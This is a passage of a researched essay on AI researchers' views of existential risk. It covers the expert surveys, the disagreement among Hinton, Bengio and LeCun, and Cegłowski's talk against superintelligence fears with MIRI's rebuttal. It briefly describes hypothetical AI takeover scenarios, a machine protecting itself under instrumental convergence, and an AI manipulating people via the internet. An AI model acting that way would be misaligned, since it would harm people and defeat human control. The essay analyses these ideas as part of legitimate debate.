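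Alexander thought competing lists exaggerated the disagreement. LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic, had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it". LeCun wanted ethics panels like those biologists had set up before genetic engineering was in wide use, but he cited Bengio in saying that there was "quite a bit of time". Alexander concluded that the two sides mostly agreed that a few bright people should start work and that nobody should panic or ban research. This is true of LeCun but overstates the agreement across the field, since Ng had said that early work on the problem would not be productive.

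### Who answered Müller and Bostrom

The AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, decades before the dispute. When he asked about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half of those who answered called it "negligible", and most of the rest called it "substantial".

The survey that both sides argued about came four decades later. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a questionnaire they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Then they asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist one day and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These are the average answers for the two worst:

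| Group | Replies | Response rate | On balance bad | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 65% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 10% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 13% | 8% |
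| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised the result as about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences the two men had organised or hosted. Among the most-cited authors and the Greek researchers, the estimated chance was about one in five, and the figure for catastrophe was less than half the overall average.

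Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only the 29 most-cited authors were leading experts in AI. He thought people who work on general intelligence might be predisposed to expect it early. That concern is reasonable, but most of those at the AGI conferences did technical work, so they were practitioners too. Excluding them separates some AI researchers from others, as the JASON panel did.

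The answers of the most-cited authors are the hardest for either side to dismiss. In the 2014 World Economic Forum article, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, reported their 8% average for catastrophe and pointed out that "on balance good" had received the highest average, 40%. But 29 people could disagree widely and still average 8%. If 25 of them had said 2% and four had said 45%, the average would have been about 8%.

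People who thought the questions were foolish may not have answered. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI who had spoken at the 2011 conference, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who never answered thought differently.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

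Oren Etzioni suspected that the choice of respondents had skewed Bostrom's results. In March 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent a survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are recognized for significant contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

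Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose "in the next 10–25 years", 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never".

This was a better sample of experienced practitioners than anything Bostrom had. Walsh names Hinton, Feigenbaum, Brooks and Norvig among those who replied. But the answers were crude, because "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the year 3000. One fellow commented, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never," according to BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*.

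Etzioni published the results that September under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He reached this conclusion by treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", a category that included 92.5% of the replies.

Russell and Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. A person can think superintelligence is 50 years away and still very dangerous. Bostrom himself thought the dates in his survey were too early. Russell was one of the 80 respondents and had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. Russell and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore catastrophic risks from climate change.

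Etzioni's critics were right that a predicted date is not a judgement about danger, although it matters because it tells us how long people have to prepare. But they overlooked the 20 fellows, a quarter of the sample, who answered "never" and so could not consistently have feared superintelligence.

Russell and Dafoe also slightly overstated their own evidence. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 people replied, so "more than half" may mean just 15, and an outcome that is "on balance bad" can fall well short of a catastrophe. They remarked that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. But every answer in Etzioni's survey was either a date or "never", so a fellow who considered superintelligence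 merely possible had no suitable option.

In his response of 2 November, Etzioni did not defend inferring safety from the dates. He stressed that scientists should use data to assess the risk and that his article had offered unique data. He also thought they all agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

### Asking about danger

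A larger survey was already complete by then. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied.

The team was not neutral, since three of the five authors, including Dafoe, had posts at Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute was among the funders. But unlike Müller and Bostrom, they left the subject of the survey out of the invitation and paid people to take part, so that those with strong views would be less likely to dominate.

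The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and the chance of a bad outcome at 10%. The medians for good and extremely good outcomes were 25% and 20%. So at least half of these researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more, though most thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one.

The 5% applies only if high-level machine intelligence arrives. The survey team now defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Someone who gives 5% on that assumption, and a 60% chance that such machines will ever exist, should put the overall risk at 3%.

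The team also showed respondents an extract from Russell's argument about badly specified objectives. Only 11% said this was not a real problem, and 70% called it at least moderately important. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Many respondents agreed with Russell about the problem and with Ng about the timing, so a reporter could have quoted the same researcher as worried or unworried, depending on the question.

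These numbers are uncertain, because they varied with the wording of the question and from one respondent to another. On average, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* within 45 years. When the team asked others about every *job*, which is logically almost the same thing, they put the 50% mark at 122 years. According to Slate Star Codex, several respondents were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

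Some of the researchers' shorter forecasts can now be checked, and they show that building AI did not make these people reliable forecasters of it, even a decade ahead. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, but chatbots were doing so by 2023. They thought AI would take about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Eight years later a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They were too optimistic about laundry, which they expected a robot to fold as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. In 2023 researchers still expected this to happen in the future.

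Walsh's survey gives some support to Brooks's complaint that outsiders overestimate machines. In January and February 2017, Walsh surveyed 200 authors at AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of an article on The Conversation, a news website. The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, as Müller and Bostrom defined it, was 2061 among the AI authors, 2065 among the roboticists and 2039 among the readers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given 2040, closer to the readers' date than to those of Walsh's experts.

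That is a real difference between practitioners and the public. But Walsh did not ask about danger, and his experts still thought such machines would more likely than not be built within about 50 years.

### Opinion since 2022

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 sample came from the same two conferences as before, and in 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published both sets of results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025.

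| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Even chance of machines doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change, even though they came to expect powerful AI sooner. But the share who called the problem Russell described important or among the most important in the field rose from 39% in 2016 to 54% in 2023. Most still did not think it more valuable to work on than other problems.

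In 2023 the team also asked some respondents directly for the probability of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had signed the 2015 letter, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Dreyfus had made much the same complaint a decade earlier. If researchers who agree with Dietterich tend to decline, the survey overstates how worried the field is. Grace, who leads the survey, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the survey's method. Her team looked for signs of such bias and found none large enough to matter much. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates,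 but those who declined may still have held different opinions from those who took part.

Of the 2,704 people who answered the 2023 survey's question about long-run effects, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Even if Dietterich is right and these almost 1,600 people are not typical of the field, they were researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, not outsiders.

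The same researchers often dismissed other people's fears. When the team asked how far people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". A researcher could consistently believe that extinction was possible and that the public was afraid of the wrong things, but many who took the risk seriously evidently thought that most people who worried about it did not understand the subject.

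Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher chances of an extremely bad outcome. This may be because the arguments become more convincing on closer study, or because people who are already worried spend more time on them, but the survey can't distinguish the two. Only about one in ten said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so most were giving an opinion on something outside their daily work.

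Other samples gave lower estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers in which the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. They also cite a 2022 study in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting nearer events. If track record is the best guide to expertise, the superforecasters' answer deserves considerable weight, although nobody has a record on questions like this one.

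A newer and larger survey seems at first to contradict Grace's. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns. Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not" and says the results do not match headlines about AI "doomers".

The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because worrying about a danger is different from estimating its probability. The 3% in Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) is a share of people, while Grace's 5% is a chance of disaster. Headlines often blur this distinction. A researcher may put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern,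 more than for any other danger on the list.

Karanam begins with the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and attributes it to "one prominent artificial intelligence researcher". That researcher is Yudkowsky, who wrote the book with Nate Soares of MIRI. Most people in the field had ignored Yudkowsky ten years earlier.

Intelligibberish also describes a survey of AI experts by Field, who found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself. Intelligibberish infers that most researchers are calm because they have not studied the question. That goes too far, since someone can know an idea without knowing its name, and studying it might not change their mind. But the result makes researchers' calm weaker evidence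 of safety, because people who have never encountered an argument have not found a mistake in it.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, the three deep-learning pioneers who had signed the 2015 letter, publicly disagreed about the danger. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, issued a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heaven's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who ran two of the leading AI companies. LeCun, by then chief scientist at Meta, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous".

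A signature on this statement is much better evidence of the signer's views than one on the 2015 letter, because nobody could sign it merely to support better engineering. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Heaven that they had deliberately chosen the word "extinction" because "existential risk" can mean different things to different people.

Bengio's change of view is the clearest. In 2015 LeCun cited him as saying there was plenty of time, but in 2023 Bengio was warning of extinction. He has since led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 30 countries backed. Hinton was already gloomy in 2015, though his main fear then was what governments would do with AI.

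After 2023, nobody could plausibly say that the people giving the warnings did not work in AI. Hinton and Bengio, who had helped invent the methods behind the systems in question, clearly belong to what Collins and Evans call the core-set for neural networks.

The practitioner test also became inconclusive. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for related work, so anyone who cites his credentials as a reason for calm must accept theirs as a reason for concern. A two-to-one count would not help much, because the three have influenced one another for decades and are a tiny sample.

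Critics could still object to the content of the warnings, regardless of the signatories' awards. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told Heaven that there was no more evidence of existential risk than there had been in 1950.

Supporters of the warnings also have to be careful about citing Hinton and Bengio as authorities. Both know far more than Hawking did about how neural networks learn, so their alarm is better evidence than his. But their expertise as practitioners has the same limits as Brooks's.

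## Judging an idea by the people who believe it

Someone who can't follow the technical arguments, and who sees Hinton and LeCun on opposite sides, might try to judge the warnings by the people who believe them. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a detailed case for doing so in a 45-minute talk at the Web Camp Zagreb conference in Croatia on 29 October 2016. The talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, shares its main title with Bostrom's book. Cegłowski was not an AI practitioner, so anyone who ignores Hawking for that reason should ignore Cegłowski too. However, he did not argue that outsiders should keep quiet, and he ended by urging his audience to think for themselves.

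He began with the physicists who were preparing to test the first atomic bomb in 1945. Somebody asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, since two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus (α) and release energy:

N-14 + N-14 → Mg-24 + α + 17.7 MeV

The danger was that each fusion might set off others. The physicists calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Cegłowski said they could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He then asked whether machine intelligence might run away in a similar way.

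### Six premises and a deadly joke

Cegłowski attributed six premises to Bostrom. First, thinking minds exist, so they are possible. Second, they arise from ordinary physics, so electronics could in principle do what a brain does. Third, many other kinds of mind are possible, and no law of nature limits intelligence to the human level, just as none stopped people from building motorcycles faster than a cheetah. Fourth, computers can still become much smaller and faster. Fifth, an artificial mind would work and redesign itself at the speed of electronics, without years of schooling. Sixth, it would want to improve itself, whatever its goals.

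If all six are true, a machine that reaches the human level could keep redesigning itself until it hit some natural limit far above us. Cegłowski illustrated this with a robot built to tell jokes. Its designers go home for the weekend, and the robot makes itself funnier and also better at improving itself. On Monday it tells them a joke and they die laughing, as does everyone else who talks to it. The robot has no malice and only wants to be funny. He called the story a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" his listeners against Bostrom's argument.

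MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, replied on 13 January in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) credits the post to Matthew Graves, a new staff writer, and Graves describes himself as a writer at MIRI in a LessWrong profile, *User:Vaniver*. The institute's website now lists the author as Matthew Gray, who is almost certainly the same person. Graves wasn't a neutral judge, because he worked for an organisation that existed to study the danger.

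Graves praised Cegłowski for laying out Bostrom's full argument but corrected the last premise. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement, where feasible, would help with many goals, not that every intelligent machine will want it. The six premises also do not cover whether the machine's goals would be harmful. Cegłowski covered this afterwards, when he explained why an AI would not share human values unless its designers built them in.

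### How his technical objections have aged

Cegłowski gave eleven objections to the argument itself. In one, he imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. If the cat refused, Hawking's intelligence wouldn't help him, and Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would be just as dependent on persuading others. Graves replied that an internet connection would be enough. Software could already trade shares and send email, so an AI could hire someone to catch the cat. He was right that an AI could act through the internet, since AI systems now browse the web, send messages and operate other programs. But nobody has shown that a much more intelligent machine could control people determined to resist it, which was the more important half of the objection.

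Another objection concerned how AI worked. Cegłowski said that it was succeeding because people trained relatively simple neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and that the trained networks were hard to understand. Both points have held up well, since the language models behind ChatGPT came from much the same approach on a far larger scale, and researchers still struggle to explain what happens inside them.

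He inferred that nobody could repeatedly "tweak" such a system to make it better, except by retraining it on more data. That claim is now out of date. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, so AI systems were helping to build their successors. People still directed much of the work, and it took far longer than the weekend the robot needed in the joke.

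Cegłowski also thought an AI would need a long childhood, perhaps decades, because it would have to learn from people at human speed. Graves replied that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 250 days a year sees 100,000 in 20 years, about as many as Britain's National Health Service sees in 3.6 hours. A machine that learned from one year of the service's records would therefore have the equivalent of almost 50,000 years of medical practice. Graves has turned out to be closer to the truth. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go within weeks by playing against itself, and language models learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

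His complaint that "we can't even build a secure webcam" has held up better. He doubted that engineers could give a machine safe values and keep them intact through thousands of rounds of redesign. Methods for aligning and monitoring AI are still imperfect, which is a better reason to fear superintelligence than to ignore it. Graves agreed that nobody should try to "solve ethics" on the first attempt, and wanted machines that people could correct and that had limited tasks.

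Progress in AI has not settled Cegłowski's objection to the orthogonality thesis. He thought a complex mind would probably have complex motives, so a machine built to make paperclips might prefer to write poems about them. Graves replied that a complicated corporation can still pursue one simple goal, such as maximising its net present value, and that complex goals need not be humane.

### The visitors in robes

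Cegłowski said that even listeners who found Bostrom persuasive had reasons to hesitate. He asked them to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit the Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". The householder questions them for an hour, finds nothing wrong with their case and ends up completely convinced.

That is the inside view, which means judging an argument by its content. Taking the outside view, the householder notices that the visitors wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Everything in the householder's experience suggests that they belong to a cult. The visitors also have a brilliant argument for ignoring that suspicion, but accepting it would mean relying on the inside view again.

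Forecasters normally use these terms for something narrower. In an example from the EA Forum, a team estimating how long it will take to design a curriculum can study the details of the task (the inside view) or look up how long similar teams took (the outside view). Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* argues that people now use the phrase for so many things that they should drop it. To take the outside view in the forecasters' sense, someone has to say which past cases are similar and how they turned out. Cegłowski relied on an impression of the people instead. If he had counted cases, the answer would have depended heavily on whether he compared AI warnings with UFO cults or with scientists' warnings about new technologies.

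He had concluded from experience that he was very easy to persuade, so he distrusted his own reactions. He used to listen to a radio show about conspiracy theories while driving home at night through the forests of Vermont, and he sometimes pulled over, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He found a name for the proper response in an essay by Scott Alexander, who had compiled the list of worried AI researchers.

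In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Alexander disputes a friend's view that people should believe any conclusion they have heard a valid argument for. In the version on Slate Star Codex, he says that when he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky convinced him, then the rebuttals did, then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing. One traced Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit, so most of them had to be wrong.

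Alexander decided that finding an argument about ancient history convincing was no evidence that it was true, so he accepted what professors of archaeology thought. He calls this refusal to be moved by arguments one can't reliably judge "epistemic learned helplessness." He limited it to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about, and said he trusted his own reasoning in most other cases. He thought people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who could discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

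Cegłowski observed that many believers in superintelligence were "freakishly smart". He asked whether something about very clever minds makes them vulnerable to the idea as well as good at spreading it. Alexander's essay suggests why they might be vulnerable, since a person who has rarely lost an argument has had little reason to distrust arguments. Alexander used this to explain a study's finding that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, with many engineers among them. But he also suggested that clever people can more safely take ideas seriously because bad arguments fool them less often. Neither man had data on whether intelligence makes people more likely to accept false claims about AI.

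Cegłowski did not set out his outside argument formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Most people can't reliably tell a true argument for a strange conclusion from a clever false one, so it means little that they can't refute it.
2. They should therefore judge the conclusion by the people who hold it and how those people behave.
3. People who fear superintelligence behave like members of a cult.
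4. The strange conclusions of such groups are usually false.
5. So most people should give the fear of superintelligence little weight, even if they can't refute the argument for it.

The suggestion about clever people supports premise 1. It also answers anyone who says that so many brilliant people could not all be wrong.

### When to distrust an argument you can't refute

Simple arithmetic shows why Premise 1 is right about many people and many subjects. Suppose a reader gives a strange claim a 5% chance of being true and then finds the argument for it convincing. A specialist who finds 90% of arguments for true claims convincing, but only 10% of arguments for false ones, should raise the estimate to 32%. An amateur who finds 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones convincing should raise it only to about 5.6%. If both figures were 90%, the estimate shouldn't change at all.

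The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*. On his definition, being open-minded towards an argument includes being willing to be significantly persuaded by it if, after spending time on it, you find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Fantl thinks people often should not be open-minded in this sense. There are clever arguments that nothing moves and that nobody is bald, but someone who can't find the flaw in them still knows that things move. He even thinks ignorance can help justify dismissing an argument, because an amateur should expect to meet arguments too sophisticated to refute, so meeting one is weak evidence that it is right.

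A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Fantl is wrong about why amateurs can safely dismiss clever arguments. A layperson can ignore a logician's ingenious case that some contradictions are true because most other logicians reject it. A layperson who didn't know that should be less sure. The reviewer adds that ignorance "cuts both ways", since someone easily fooled by bad arguments against a belief could have adopted it because of equally bad arguments. The reviewer also worries that Fantl's rule would let people acquire a belief and then avoid the evidence against it.

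The reviewer is right, and the objection matters a great deal for AI. The householder has strong reasons to think no UFO is coming and can trust that astronomers would have noticed one. A reader in 2016 had no comparable grounds for thinking superintelligence would be safe, and the survey Grace and her colleagues ran that spring shows that the experts had not rejected the danger. Someone who deferred to AI researchers as Alexander deferred to archaeologists would end up with an estimate of the risk close to theirs, which was above zero.

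Anyone who can't judge Bostrom's argument should also be careful with Cegłowski's. His talk is funny and full of memorable comparisons, such as the Australian soldiers with machine guns who failed to wipe out the emus in the 1930s. Such stories can persuade people whether or not they apply to machines.

### Where an idea comes from

Premise 2 can easily become the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is false. In 1932, the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. The next year, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard (1968) says in *Reminiscences* that he took the book for mere fiction when he read it, but that he later understood what a chain reaction would mean because he had read it. A critic could truthfully have said that his fear of atomic bombs came from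 science fiction, but that had no bearing on whether the bombs would work.

How a belief spreads can be legitimate evidence, though, if it shows that people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. Suppose a rumour that a bank is about to fail spreads because people enjoy repeating it. A depositor learns nothing from how many people repeat it, but hasn't learned that the bank is sound either, and still has to look at its accounts.

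Cegłowski thought the idea of superintelligence appealed to people because it promised immortality. He counted four versions of this promise, from medical machines that keep the body young to computer copies of the dead. If he was right, the number of believers is poor evidence that they are correct. But the promise of eternal life explains hopes for AI better than fears of it, and it does not explain Hinton's gloom well.

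Graves objected to outside arguments in general because they work equally well against the truth. He imagined one clown who says 2 + 2 = 4 and another who says 2 + 2 = 5. A critic can mock either for being a clown, but subtracting 2 from both sides twice refutes only the second clown's claim, because it leaves 0 = 1. Graves thought a useful objection should be more persuasive against falsehoods than against truths, as the subtraction is.

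The example is slightly unfair, because appearances can help to separate true claims from false ones. If clowns get their sums wrong more often than other people do, the costume is a reason for doubt until someone checks the sum. Graves allowed for this. He accepted that a person should give some weight to signs that an idea is "crankish", but said that "argument screens off evidence from authority". In symbols, let *H* be the claim, *A* the argument for it and *C* what the person making it looks like. Once a listener has assessed *A*, *C* should make no further difference:

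P(*H* | *A*, *C*) = P(*H* | *A*)

This holds for anyone who can assess the argument fully, as everyone can with 2 + 2. It fails for the young Alexander reading Velikovsky, because he couldn't tell whether the argument was good, so the author's reputation was still useful evidence. Graves and Cegłowski could both be right, since Graves was thinking of people who can check the reasoning and Cegłowski of people who can't. If so, Cegłowski's advice gives AI researchers, or anyone else able to study the question properly, no reason to judge the idea by appearances alone.

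### Do the believers look like a cult?

Cegłowski listed many bad signs among people who believed in AI risk, mostly from Silicon Valley. He disliked the "megalomania" of people who want to take over the world before a machine does, and the rich men who think they are Batman. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who had assigned teams to reinvent cities. He had also seen self-described rationalists call people they considered ineffective "non-player characters", a video-game term for characters the computer controls. Like other critics, he called the belief a form of religion.

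These are anecdotes, and several are about people who were enthusiastic about technology rather than afraid of it. Ray Kurzweil, one of his examples of craziness, believed that he would never die. Graves replied that if appearances counted, the worried side looked respectable. He named ten researchers, including Russell, Hinton, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, though a list of ten can't show what the typical believer was like.

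Graves also had good answers to the individual complaints. Cegłowski had said that anyone who accepts the danger must also accept a set of odd beliefs, such as tiny machines that can make anything, the colonisation of the galaxy and the theory that we live in a computer simulation. Graves replied that people can hold these beliefs separately, and he himself found the simulation theory "deeply questionable". He added that anyone who had accurately predicted the effects of the Industrial Revolution at its start would have sounded extreme.

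Graves was less convincing about grandiosity. He granted that it would be surprising to live at such an important moment, but said there had been others, such as the invention of agriculture, and that enough evidence should persuade us that this is one. Cegłowski's main complaint was that if trillions of future lives depend on AI, it seems irrational to work on malaria or poverty. He had heard similar reasoning under communism, where people had to put up with shortages until the leaders had fixed the world. Graves did not address this complaint, and it remains a fair warning about how people may use the argument, even if the danger is real.

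Graves answered the charge that believers see themselves as lone heroes by saying that he wanted many more researchers to share the work and did not care who got the credit. He hoped the work would "just feel like normal research" in ten years. That hope proved well founded, since by 2023 most of the researchers in Grace's survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

Graves answered the worry about megalomania by recommending that developers give their first advanced systems modest goals, which would be easier to get right. That is sensible engineering, but it doesn't show that the developers themselves are modest. Cegłowski also thought that believers would want to collect everyone's data, since AI depends on it. Graves could not see the connection. He had some reason for doubt, because a company that wants data for its products will collect it whether or not its staff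 fear superintelligence.

Cegłowski claimed, without offering a count, that wilder ideas brought people more credibility in the field. Graves, who also offered no count, had the opposite impression, that researchers took more interest in Bostrom than in Kurzweil because Bostrom's ideas were better reasoned.

Graves came closest to agreeing with the charge that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fascinating to think about but impossible to test. He called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI a huge problem. MIRI tried to reduce it by stating ideas precisely enough for others to find the mistakes. This precision can help expose a bad theorem, but it can't show that a theorem describes the machines people will build. The criticism is stronger than anything Cegłowski said about the believers' characters, and it would apply equally if a respected professor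 held the same beliefs.

Graves also listed five propositions and said that he would become much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any of them. He believed the orthogonality thesis, and that more computing ability generally brings more power. He thought self-improvement could produce a feedback loop with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. He also thought that there were strong economic incentives to build machines that maximise a goal, and that a general problem-solver would be easier to build without empathy than with it. By saying what would change his mind, Graves behaved very differently from the visitors, who had an answer to every doubt.

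The last complaint was that believers start to imitate the scheming machines they imagine. Graves doubted that the believers were worse than other programmers. He added that nobody should decide how much to spend on nuclear security based on their opinion of the physicist Leo Szilard's temperament.

### Would the test have rejected Szilard?

Szilard is a hard case for premise 4 because he was both strange and right. He kept two packed suitcases in his room in Berlin and left Germany soon after Hitler came to power. In 1932 a friend told him that humanity could save itself from endless wars only by trying to leave the Earth. Szilard replied that if he ever agreed, he would go into nuclear physics, since only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system. While working on the chain reaction in London, he spent whole mornings thinking in a hotel bathtub. By Cegłowski's standards, his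 interests in saving the world, leaving the planet and science fiction would all have counted against him.

Experts gave Leo Szilard little encouragement. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise £2,000 for Szilard's experiments and failed. In 1939, when Szilard wanted to keep uranium research secret because it might lead to a bomb, Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Asked to explain, Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

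Before the discovery of fission, experts could reasonably treat Szilard as something of a crank, according to the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. In its account, the patent he first applied for in 1934 contained a good idea surrounded by mistakes. Szilard needed an element that gives off two neutrons when it absorbs one, and he had no evidence that any element did. Some of his proposed reactions relied on particles made of two or four neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed.

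People who warn about AI are fond of this story, which also appears in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They chose it because Szilard turned out to be right, and nobody has counted the eccentrics with equally alarming ideas who were wrong. A 2015 study by Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, found that Szilard had made several important correct predictions. But his patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention, according to MIRI's summary of the study, *New report* (2015).

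Premise 4 may well be true. Graves himself accepted that most people who expected the world to be transformed soon had been wrong, but he objected to rejecting a particular claim because of that record. Many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost. The same reasoning would have led people to dismiss the plant scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that his work would save a billion lives. Graves thought that missing every such exception was acceptable where experiments are cheap, but could be fatal where they are not.

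Cegłowski's talk contains two more examples that count against his rule. The physicists of 1945 took the bizarre fear that a bomb test could set the atmosphere on fire seriously enough to calculate whether it would. He also pointed out that the alchemists, whose strange ideas may have come from mercury poisoning, were right that one metal could become another, although they had no idea how.

Szilard behaved differently from the visitors, and someone taking the outside view could have noticed. He looked for the element he needed, and gave up when his last good candidate, indium, failed. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. A few weeks later he learned that German chemists had split uranium, and he saw at once that it might be the one he was looking for. He borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the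 neutrons in a single afternoon at Columbia University.

Someone could reasonably have dismissed Szilard in 1934, but should have reconsidered after the news about uranium. A listener who left Zagreb unconvinced by Bostrom had similar reasons to reconsider once machines could write essays and pass a bar exam. Reconsidering did not require accepting the whole theory. In 1939 Fermi still doubted that a chain reaction would work, but he did the experiment too, with a neutron source borrowed from Szilard.

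## Is belief in AI risk a religion?

Cegłowski said that believers in superintelligence resemble a cult, and he also made the more specific charge that they have invented a religion. That charge has lasted better than most of his technical objections. In June 2026, almost ten years after the talk, it was still reaching new readers through Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?*

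These critics compare belief in AI risk to eschatology, religious teaching about the end of the world and what follows it. A critic who says that fear of AI is eschatology in disguise could mean that people who talk about AI risk use religious language, which a few quotations are enough to show. The critic could also mean that the belief has the same structure as an end-times belief. To show that, the critic needs a definition of end-times beliefs that wasn't written with AI in mind and doesn't also fit many ordinary beliefs.

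Or the critic could mean that the belief is therefore false or irrational. The critic needs evidence about machines to show that it is false, and evidence about the believers to show that it is irrational, for instance that they would go on believing whatever happened. Showing that the belief is irrational doesn't show that it is false, because people sometimes hold true beliefs for bad reasons.

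### Demons and other figures of speech

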